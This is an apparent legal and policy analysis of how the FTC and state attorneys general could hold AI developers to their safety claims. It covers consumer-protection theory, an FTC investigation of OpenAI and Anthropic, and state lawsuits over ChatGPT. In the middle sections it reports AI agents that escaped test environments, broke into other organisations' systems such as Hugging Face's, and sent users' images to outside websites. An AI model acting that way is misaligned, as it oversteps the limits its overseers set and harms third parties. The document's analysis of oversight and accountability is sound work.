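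Schools bought Evolv's scanners to protect students and staff, and the safety claims were plainly material to that decision even though the schools were not themselves in danger. The same would largely be true of a hospital that bought a chatbot because the developer said it would not give patients dangerous advice. This reasoning is harder to extend to a pledge that protects people with no connection to the customer.

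### DoNotPay, Cox Media Group and Rytr

DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC issued an order against it in January 2025 over the claim that it could replace a human lawyer. The 2026 case against Cox Media Group and two smaller companies concerned "Active Listening", a service they sold to businesses. They claimed it used AI to target advertisements based on conversations that people's phones and other devices picked up with their consent. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone's conversations, and the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

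The exception is Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. Under President Biden, the FTC alleged that the service gave people the means to deceive others, and Rytr agreed to an order barring it from offering any service for generating reviews. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order that December.

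The FTC later said that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, because it had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use it illegally. The decision might offer less protection to a developer whose own tests showed that criminals could easily use its model for fraud, since those results might give the developer reason to know.

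DiResta concludes that the FTC has become less willing to treat possible misuse as a reason to restrict AI tools, but still pursues false claims about what they can do. The FTC's other recent cases fit this pattern. Air AI, for example, sold conversational AI to small businesses by promising substantial income, and the proposed order against it includes an $18 million judgment. On this record, the FTC would be most likely to bring a case over a measurable safety claim that a developer makes to buyers about its product, such as "blocks 99% of attempts at misuse".

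The Rytr decision also shows a weakness in consent orders, which is that the FTC can drop one when its leadership changes, even though the company agreed to it. A developer under an order about model safety might therefore have good reason to wait for the next election.

### The proposed policy statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC issued its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which President Trump had ordered it to write in December 2025. Both commissioners voted to invite comments until 31 July. The FTC had not published a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would bind nobody, since a policy statement is normally "the least binding form of guidance from an agency", according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

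The FTC argues that by selling AI systems as tools for solving problems, companies imply that the systems give the best answers they reasonably can. It adds that users have come to trust these systems. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that one developer found people accept an AI system's output without further checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC concludes that a reasonable user expects a system to pursue the user's own objective, which usually includes accuracy. A company that deliberately steers its system towards a different objective without telling anyone has probably deceived its users.

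The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". In the FTC's view, it makes no difference whether a company steers its model for this reason, in response to public pressure, or to promote its own policy preferences. Ordinary errors, including fabricated answers (hallucinations), are not deceptive in themselves, because they come from the limits of the technology. But a company could deceive people by misstating how often these errors happen.

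A company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts other objectives first. The FTC wants this disclosure to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the system departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

This theory would require very different evidence from the Workado case, where the FTC could compare a published number with test results. The FTC would have to infer a promise from a company's general marketing, then show what the company was trying to achieve when it trained the model. A wrong answer from the model would prove little, because it might be unintentional. The FTC would need the company's training instructions or internal messages, which it could demand in an investigation.

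### The theory and state AI laws

The FTC's claim that federal law displaces conflicting state AI laws rests on the same theory. The FTC says a company might change a model's output to avoid liability for discriminatory results under Colorado's AI Act. This would deceive users unless the company disclosed the change. In the FTC's view, a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5.

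Colorado's AI law does not obviously require companies to suppress accuracy. The state replaced its original act in May 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses using the tools must notify the people affected. According to *Comments* (2026), a joint submission from the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, it is inaccurate to describe this as a law that makes companies "suppress accuracy".

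The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with Section 5. The FTC's disclosure rule also weakens its case for preemption because, as Steptoe noted, a company could satisfy both Colorado and the federal government by following Colorado's law and prominently telling its users that it was doing so.

### What AI companies promise about accuracy

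ICLE examined statements from six providers to test the claim that companies promise accurate answers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Gab AI and xAI. All six warn that their systems can be wrong. OpenAI has written that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on Claude's output without checking it independently. ICLE found no promise of perfect accuracy or complete ideological neutrality, so it saw little reason for users to expect either. It thought xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" resembled puffery.

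These warnings address only part of the FTC's theory, because a company that warns users about mistakes has not told them that it deliberately trained its model to give certain wrong answers. ICLE's argument that the FTC must first identify a definite promise is stronger, because much of the marketing the agency cites is vague.

The FTC wrote that companies represent that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible". In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) focus on the word "aim", which they say describes an aspiration. They also note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to act on a petition about Fox News' slogan, "Fair and Balanced", because there was no way to assess the slogan without evaluating the news itself.

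The comparison with Fox News is strong because the FTC could hardly judge whether a chatbot's politics are balanced without taking a political position. The point about the word "aim" is weaker. A company that says it aims for accuracy is describing its intentions. If its internal documents show that it was training the model for something else, the statement is false, and the FTC could prove this without deciding what a balanced answer would be.

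EFF and its co-signers argue that the FTC has no unsteered model to use as a baseline. A model is of little practical use after initial training alone, so developers put it through post-training, in which they teach it to answer questions and often use people's ratings to decide which answers it should prefer. Every stage involves choices about what a good answer is. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

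The three groups approve of cases like Workado's, where the company could fix the problem by dropping a false claim. Under the proposal, however, a company might have to redesign its model or publish a disclaimer about its own ideology. The groups also point out that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on what users expect, although it requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims.

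The groups also fear selective enforcement. xAI's Grok at one point answered unrelated questions with references to "white genocide" in South Africa, and according to the groups, the FTC had taken no action against xAI as of July 2026. Meanwhile, President Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". This objection would matter even if the legal theory were sound, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong.

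ICLE and the three groups rely on the First Amendment, especially Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to display as protected expression. They say that developers' choices about what a chatbot says deserve similar protection. But ICLE accepts that the FTC may investigate whether companies honour their "concrete representations", and the three groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs a product to do something other than what the company says it does. Even if these critics are right about the proposal, the FTC could still pursue a developer for lying about its safety tests.

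### Safety training and safety pledges

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making nerve gas. Read literally, the FTC's theory covers these refusals, because they put another objective ahead of what the user asked for. But an open refusal is unlikely to deceive anyone, since the user can see that the model has declined and most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse a request like that.

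Hidden safeguards would carry more legal risk. Suppose a developer trains its model to give vague or incomplete answers about dangerous viruses without disclosing that anything is withheld. A legitimate researcher might assume such an answer is the best the model can do, which is the kind of misunderstanding the FTC describes. The developer's good motive would be no defence under the proposal. The developer could protect itself by disclosing in the answer that something was left out, but this would also alert the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

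Some changes to a model's behaviour make it both safer and more accurate. OpenAI reworked its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls that change "a subjective editorial decision" in its *Public Comment re*. The FTC would have little reason to object to it. It would have a better case against a company that knowingly kept a flattering model because users came back to it more often.

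The FTC's main examples concern ideology, and it may not want to challenge safeguards against weapons. But people disagree about which safety rules are ideological. A future FTC could use the same theory against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science, as EFF and its co-signers warn.

The theory could help an enforcer act on a broken safety pledge if the pledge describes how the company trains its model. In a footnote, the FTC quotes Anthropic's marketing of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC uses the phrase as evidence of what companies promise about accuracy, but it is also an express promise about safety. If a developer advertised its model that way while secretly sacrificing safety to keep users engaged, the FTC could rely on that express promise instead of inferring one from general marketing. Many safety pledges are also worded as aims, and the FTC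 maintains that a company can deceive people about its aims.

The theory would add little to a case about a company's other conduct, such as a broken pledge to hire an auditor or to stop training a dangerous model, because those pledges do not describe what the model is designed to do for its user. It would also apply poorly to a safeguard that a developer built in good faith but that failed, since the FTC distinguishes technical limits from deliberate steering.

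## The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 the FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers over dangers their products might pose to consumers. The investigation lets the agency compare what these companies said about safety with their internal records, which outsiders can rarely do. By early December the FTC had not publicly accused any of them of breaking the law.

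Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems, including Hugging Face's, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), the companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents by late September, though many were failed attempts and most are not known to have harmed anyone.

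### What the FTC has confirmed

The New York Post first reported the investigation on 30 September, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed it the same day. The spokesperson said the investigation had begun in the summer and concerned possible violations of the FTC Act, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the other details reported that day came from unnamed officials.

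These officials' accounts of when and why the investigation began are hard to reconcile. One told the Post that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened it "a few weeks ago" and before the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had disclosed that incident ten weeks earlier. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official who spoke to Reuters, possibly the same person, said only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the incident made the matter more urgent. The order of events could matter if a company claims that the FTC is targeting it for political reasons, because an investigation that followed a serious incident is easier to justify.

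On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was gathering information about potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The contents of the demands are known only from an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

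On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson confirmed this and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). As of early December, no later step in the investigation had become public.

The FTC also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and published a report. In July Anthropic was discussing a similar review of its own incidents, in which METR would see all the transcripts, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post. METR's files could help the FTC check the companies' accounts. But developers could become more reluctant to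 give outside evaluators access, since a regulator may obtain anything an evaluator writes down.

A civil investigative demand does not necessarily lead to a lawsuit. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand in which the FTC asked OpenAI about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people and about a leak of users' data. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over it. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their products' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders simply to study an industry, whereas a civil investigative demand must concern a possible violation of the law.

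### Building a deception case

To bring a deception case, the FTC would need a particular statement to challenge. Its lawyers would probably search the marketing materials for claims about security and testing, then check the incident records for facts that contradict them. This may be why demands about hacking incidents also cover marketing. The lawyers would also look for claims the company had no evidence for.

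They would then work out what the company knew and when. The FTC does not have to prove intent, but the timing shows what evidence the company had when it made the claim and whether it repeated the claim after learning of a problem. The timing also affects whether the FTC can win money for customers, because a first offender usually has to pay only if its conduct was plainly dishonest.

Suppose a developer tells banks and hospitals in a sales presentation that its agents run in contained environments. (Brinsa gives a similar claim as an example of what the FTC could test.) In April, one of the agents escapes during a test and breaks into another company's systems. An engineer discovers this in June, and the developer tells its customers in August. Its sales staff use the same presentation throughout.

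The first issue is what "contained" meant to the people who saw the presentation. A bank's security manager knows that no barrier is perfect, and would probably understand the word to mean that the developer uses strong barriers and checks that they work. One escape would not necessarily make that claim false, but it might be enough to do so if the presentation said that agents "cannot" reach outside systems.

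The developer's best defence is that the escape happened in its own laboratory, while the presentation described the product it sells. OpenAI and Anthropic could both make this argument. They ran the tests behind the real incidents with their usual safeguards reduced or removed, and Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what happened, according to Brinsa. If customers' agents ran behind different barriers that held, the sales claim may have been true. The FTC would have to show that the product and the tests relied on the same barriers, or that a reasonable customer would have thought the claim covered both.

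If the developer defends itself by telling customers that its standard safeguards would have stopped the agent, it is making another claim that needs evidence. The FTC could ask whether anyone had repeated the test with those safeguards switched on.

The FTC's case would be strongest for sales made between June and August, when someone at the company knew about the escape and customers did not. Leaving out the escape could have made the presentation misleading even if it was still literally true. The developer might reply that it needed time to investigate and did not want to reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers. That might justify delaying publication of the details, but it would not explain why sales staff kept using the presentation.

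Sales made between April and June would be harder to challenge. The claim may already have been false, but nobody at the developer knew about the escape, so the FTC would probably focus on whether the developer had ever tested its barriers. Anthropic's real incidents are closer to this situation. Brinsa writes that the earliest occurred in April and that Anthropic found them in late July, then disclosed them within days. That gap raises questions about Anthropic's monitoring but doesn't suggest that it hid what it knew.

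Materiality would be the easiest element to prove. The claim is express, so the FTC would presume that it mattered to buyers, and it would probably have direct evidence too. Large companies often send suppliers detailed security questions before signing a contract, and the FTC could use a bank's questions about containment to show that the answer affected the bank's decision. The buyers in this example are businesses, but the FTC has brought cases on behalf of business customers, including the small businesses that bought Air AI's product.

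The FTC would have more trouble using the same records to enforce a safety pledge. Suppose the developer's safety framework, but not its sales presentation, says that it will keep dangerous models in secure environments during testing. The April escape might contradict the framework more directly than it does the presentation, because the framework is explicitly about tests. But the FTC would have to show that the framework mattered to customers, who may never have read it. Curi's source did not mention safety frameworks or voluntary commitments among the documents the FTC wants, though the request for documents about safeguards could easily cover them.

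### Unfairness without a promise

The FTC could avoid having to find a suitable statement by arguing that a developer's conduct was unfair. It would have to define the practice carefully. Testing dangerous models is not unfair in itself, but the FTC might object to a company that ran such tests without checking its barriers or promptly reviewing what its agents had done.

The FTC made a similar argument against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system wrongly identified shoppers as shoplifters. According to FTC staff in *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025), the agency alleged that Rite Aid took no reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before using it or to monitor its errors afterwards. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The injury to consumers was easy to identify because the people harmed were shoppers,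 many of whom had been followed or accused in front of others.

Most of the known victims in the AI incidents were organisations that had bought nothing from the developer. This would not necessarily defeat an unfairness claim. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for a website that fraudsters used to create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. The account holders were not Neovi's customers, and most could not have protected themselves because they had never heard of it. A company hacked by someone else's AI agent could make the same argument. But the account holders lost their own money, and a court might be less willing to treat a technology company as an injured consumer. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the hack exposed the data of the hacked company's users.

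The victims of one disclosed incident were clearly consumers. OpenAI said in September that its agents had sent 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users to outside websites, Brinsa reports. The users had not opted out of having their data used for training, so OpenAI might argue that they could have avoided the harm. That argument seems weak, because someone who lets a company train on a photo does not expect it to appear on another website. The leak's small scale is a bigger difficulty for the FTC, which would have to show that leaking 53 images was a substantial injury or that the same practice was likely to cause more leaks.

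The FTC would also have to weigh any injury against the benefits of testing. Developers sometimes remove safeguards in tests to find out what a model can do, and the results can lead them to stop a dangerous release. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly in safety tests, Walker reports. A ruling that discouraged such tests could leave consumers worse off. The FTC would answer that better barriers and closer monitoring preserve most of the benefit, which is probably right if these measures cost little compared with the tests themselves.

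In September, Chairman Ferguson said that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks should be liable for any harm, according to BNN Bloomberg. That rule would be stricter than Section 5, under which a company that took sensible precautions but was unlucky could still win on the balance of costs and benefits. Congress or a state legislature could adopt Ferguson's rule, but the FTC can't impose it through an unfairness case.

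### Risks and organisations outside the FTC's reach

Many safety frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, FTC staff wrote in a post that "speculation about human extinction is well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns." The post does not bind the commissioners, but it is consistent with the unfairness test, which excludes speculative harm.

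The incidents of 2026 have made part of this risk less speculative, because an agent that breaks into a real company's systems has caused a concrete injury. The FTC can investigate that injury without deciding whether AI might one day kill everyone. A broken pledge about biological weapons would still be hard to challenge unless someone had been hurt as a result or had bought the product because of the pledge.

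The FTC also has limited jurisdiction over nonprofits. The FTC Act covers companies organised for their own profit or that of their members. The Supreme Court has allowed the agency to pursue a nonprofit trade association whose for-profit members benefited financially from its work, but an independent research charity is much harder to reach. The FTC probably could not sue METR over a misleading evaluation, but it can demand METR's documents, because the law on civil investigative demands covers anyone who may hold relevant evidence. This limit on jurisdiction does not protect Anthropic or OpenAI's main business, because both are for-profit companies, even though a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI.

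### Political control of the investigation

The FTC chooses which companies to investigate and can drop a case without explaining why. Until recently, its commissioners had some protection from political pressure in those choices. A 1935 Supreme Court decision about a fired FTC commissioner had let Congress bar presidents from firing members of such agencies at will. The court overturned that decision in Trump v. Slaughter, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

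The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two commissioners who had dissented from Facebook's 2019 settlement. President Trump fired her in 2025, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could do so over policy, according to ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2026). A commissioner who wants to sue a developer the President favours, or to drop a case against one he dislikes, now risks being fired. This makes the FTC a less reliable enforcer of safety pledges, because its willingness to act may depend on a company's relations with the White House. Still, there is a reasonable argument that an agency with this much discretion should answer to someone voters can remove.

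Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group set up to deal with advanced AI, which ties the investigation even more closely to the administration. In early October, according to Curi, the group responded to what it regarded as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. Ferguson therefore helps lead both a group that has criticised Anthropic's conduct and the agency deciding whether to bring a case against it.

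If the FTC brought the case before its own administrative judge, Anthropic could ask Ferguson to step aside when the commissioners reviewed the decision. In 1970 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order partly because the agency's chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. The FTC could avoid this problem by suing in federal court, where a judge from outside the agency would decide.

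The government has given mixed reasons for the investigation. The unnamed official who spoke to the Post said that the FTC wanted to preserve American dominance in AI and was not telling the companies to stop or change anything. The official also said that existing law was sufficient, according to a Chinese-language account of the interview by 杨, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*. Ferguson has said that unsafe AI systems should not be released, but has also accused AI companies of frightening the public to win regulations that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. These positions are compatible, since a company can exaggerate distant dangers and neglect present ones. But that accusation gives the companies some reason to suspect that the FTC is also investigating them because of what they have said about AI policy.

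Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi writes that the FTC's demands for its executives' testimony appear to confirm this. The demands arrived on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, and Anthropic was the only company whose executives the FTC confirmed calling to testify. However, OpenAI received a document demand on the same day as Anthropic, and people at other companies must testify too. The public evidence is consistent with either a political campaign against Anthropic or an ordinary investigation of two companies that had each disclosed serious incidents.

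A company that thinks the FTC has singled it out can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand. If they refuse, the company can decline to comply, and the FTC must then ask a federal court to enforce it. Judges usually do so, but in August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. The FTC appealed. To make a similar argument, Anthropic would need evidence that the FTC was punishing it for its views on AI policy, and the FTC could point to the incidents as an independent reason to investigate.

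No comparable remedy exists if the FTC is too lenient. Courts almost never review an agency's decision not to bring a case, and customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. If the administration lost interest in the investigation, any consumer protection case over the same statements would have to rely on state law.

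## State lawsuits over what OpenAI said about ChatGPT's safety

State attorneys general can sue an AI developer whether or not the FTC does, and by early December 2026 at least eleven had sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June, followed by eight more states on 14 October and California in November. Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Most of these cases are mainly about harm linked to people's use of ChatGPT. California's is about AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests, which is closer to the dangers that safety pledges address.

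### How an attorney general's suit works

When an attorney general sues to enforce a state's consumer protection law, the state usually has to prove that a statement was likely to mislead people, under a test similar to the FTC's, but not that anyone relied on it or lost money. Under Arkansas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, for example, a private person can sue only over a financial loss caused by relying on the deception, while the attorney general can sue without identifying anyone who lost money that way.

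Unlike the FTC, most states can ask a judge for a civil penalty for every violation, including the first. The judge can also issue an injunction, which orders the company to stop, and can often make it repay customers.

States differ in what they must prove about the company's state of mind. Arkansas bans "knowingly" making false claims about a product's characteristics, but its act also bans deceptive practices more broadly. Florida can collect penalties only for wilful violations, which include those where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Iowa can get an injunction against a false claim without proving that the company knew it was false. In any of these states, an attorney general who can prove knowledge has a better chance of a large penalty, which helps explain why the complaints against OpenAI focus on what its executives knew.

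States also define unfairness differently. Florida's complaint relies on a test under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The FTC stopped treating immorality as a separate ground in 1980, so Florida's judges have more freedom to find reckless conduct unfair. But Florida's consumer protection act excludes claims for personal injury or death, and the complaint describes suicides and shootings, so OpenAI will probably argue that the exclusion removes much of the case. Florida can reply that it is seeking penalties for the marketing. It has also sued for negligence and other wrongs that do cover injuries.

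### The complaints

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on 1 June, bringing ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence "while falsely assuring users it was safe". The state expressly disclaimed any federal claim, which should help it keep the case in state court.

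The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state sued separately in its own courts, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent.

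Arkansas has sued eight OpenAI companies, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The state alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, fed delusions, given bad medical advice and helped people plan violence. It also alleges that OpenAI knew of these risks but still sold the chatbot as safe and suitable for teenagers.

Florida makes much the same argument. These are some of the statements it attacks or uses as evidence:

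| What OpenAI or Altman said | What Florida says OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | Children can use ChatGPT without linking their account to a parent's, and the free version does not check ages |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | OpenAI's own 2023 report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | In 2024 OpenAI cut safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week so that it could launch a day before Google's rival model |
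| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT makes mistakes and invents facts, which OpenAI's advertisements do not mention |
| OpenAI will give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI | The team received 1–2%, mostly on OpenAI's oldest hardware |

Florida opens its complaint by quoting the first statement and responding, "Not so." But "Built with safety in mind" is hard to prove false because OpenAI did build some protections, and a court could call the phrase puffery. Florida would do better to argue that the overall impression is misleading. A parent who reads a page about parental controls may conclude that they can supervise their child's use of ChatGPT, but a teenager can avoid the controls by using an unlinked account.

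The claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is a better target, because parents might well rely on it when deciding whether to let their children use ChatGPT. Florida's evidence of what OpenAI knew is mixed. OpenAI can say that it disclosed the risk in the published GPT-4 report, though few parents read technical reports, and a company usually can't cure a misleading advertisement by publishing the truth elsewhere. The report's warning was also general, and Florida would have a much stronger case with internal figures on how often ChatGPT gave dangerous answers to teenagers while OpenAI was reassuring their parents.

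OpenAI's claim that safety is "core" to its mission is a statement of values, so the allegation about GPT-4o does little to disprove it. The allegation would matter more if OpenAI had told customers that the model went through its full safety process. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. Florida alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that employees were dismayed to see the framework treated as an afterthought. A company that says a particular model passed the tests in its framework is making a claim of present fact, even if the framework is mostly promises.

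Much of Florida's evidence about OpenAI's management comes from press reports, especially an April 2026 New Yorker article. These reports are enough to start a lawsuit, but the state will need documents and witnesses at trial. It can demand both from OpenAI if the case survives the company's first attempts to have it dismissed.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's promise to set aside computing power for safety research is the clearest safety pledge in the table. In July 2023, the company announced that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team it had formed to work on this problem in May 2024.

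Florida would have trouble winning a deception case over this pledge alone. The four years do not end until July 2027, and the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which is probably a small fraction of what it has now, so the company could in theory still supply the full amount. The state would have to show that OpenAI never intended to do so, or that it kept advertising the pledge after giving up on it. If OpenAI refused the team's managers hardware from the first month, that would be useful evidence of its original intention.

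Even then, few people chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided its computing power. The pledge probably mattered more to researchers deciding where to work, and consumer protection law does little for them. Florida's first count lists ten examples of unfair practices, and the pledge is not among them. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October complaints call the pledge, OpenAI's nonprofit status and other measures a façade of safety. A broken pledge used this way can help persuade a judge that OpenAI put its products ahead of safety, without being a violation in itself.

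### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. It says its version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

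The safeguards are relevant to whether ChatGPT is reasonably safe now, but they are a weaker answer to claims about earlier advertising, because OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025. The average time users spend on ChatGPT is also less reassuring, because the complaints concern people who talked to it for hours, and the average can be low even if a small group uses it very heavily.

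No court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether any of these statements was deceptive.

### How the penalty adds up

Arkansas is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, and twice as much if the victim was elderly or disabled, according to Stan. It is also seeking damages and repayment for users. The total depends mainly on what counts as one violation.

In 2012 an Arkansas judge counted each of 4,569 letters to doctors about the antipsychotic drug Risperdal as a separate violation of the same act, and fined a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary $2,500 per letter, or about $11.4 million in total. The Arkansas Supreme Court threw out the fine in 2014 because the trial judge had admitted improper evidence. Violations are harder to count when the claim is on a website, because it has no fixed number of recipients.

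Suppose Arkansas proves that OpenAI made five misleading statements and left each of them online for two years, during which 400,000 Arkansans used ChatGPT. (These numbers are invented.) The maximum basic penalty could be any of the following:

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement | 5 | $50,000 |
| Each statement on each day | 3,650 | $36.5 million |
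| Each user | 400,000 | $4 billion |
| Each statement to each user | 2,000,000 | $20 billion |

How a state counts violations can affect the total penalty more than the maximum per violation does. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, four times as much as Arkansas, but under its statute, repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create more violations. If an Iowa judge treated each of the five statements as one violation, the total penalty could not exceed $200,000.

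An Arkansas judge is very unlikely to award $20 billion. The $10,000 figure is a maximum, the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the state would have to explain why someone who never saw a statement should count. But OpenAI cannot be sure which counting method a judge will choose. That uncertainty gives the state a strong position in settlement talks even if its evidence is only fairly good.

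### A pause on testing

Arkansas is also asking the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The state wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. In September, Florida asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development while the state's case continues, Stan reports. The other October suits seek penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, according to *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026).

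These requests go well beyond the usual remedy for a false statement. A company can stop deceiving people by withdrawing a claim or making it true, and neither requires it to stop testing models. To win a pause in testing, Arkansas would probably have to show that the testing was an illegal business practice. It cites this year's incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests. Iowa has brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, which gives a judge a more direct basis for an order about testing.

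A judge may also hesitate to control a California laboratory from a county court in Arkansas. OpenAI also could not know how to comply with the proposed ban on self-improving models, because there is no agreed way to show that a model will act in line with human values. The outside monitors are more practical, since they resemble the independent assessor in Facebook's consent orders. A court could ask them to check specific things, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet and whether staff receive an alert when an agent leaves it.

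### Meta's $18 billion settlement

The states' recent success against Meta makes their threats more credible. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. That is more than three times what Facebook paid the federal government in 2019. Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Unlike a safety pledge, these measures are binding, but only on Meta. Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, presumably because it didn't want to bear the cost alone.

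The 33 states that jointly sued Meta in federal court in 2023 alleged that its published reports suggested users rarely saw harmful content, while its own surveys found that they saw it much more often. The states also accused Meta of designing its products to keep children hooked and of illegally collecting young children's data. The $18 billion settlement covered all of these claims, so it is a poor guide to what false safety statements alone would cost.

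Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits against OpenAI combine claims similar to those against Meta. But the states had much stronger evidence against Meta, including internal research that former employee Frances Haugen made public in 2021, and they spent almost three years litigating before the settlement. The suits against OpenAI are only months old, and no court has yet tested their evidence at trial.

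### From users to everyone else

State consumer protection laws are best suited to specific claims about a product that people use, such as whether a chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old or will alert parents if their child talks about suicide. The people who hear these claims are also the people at risk. Many other safety pledges concern risks to people who may never have heard of the company.

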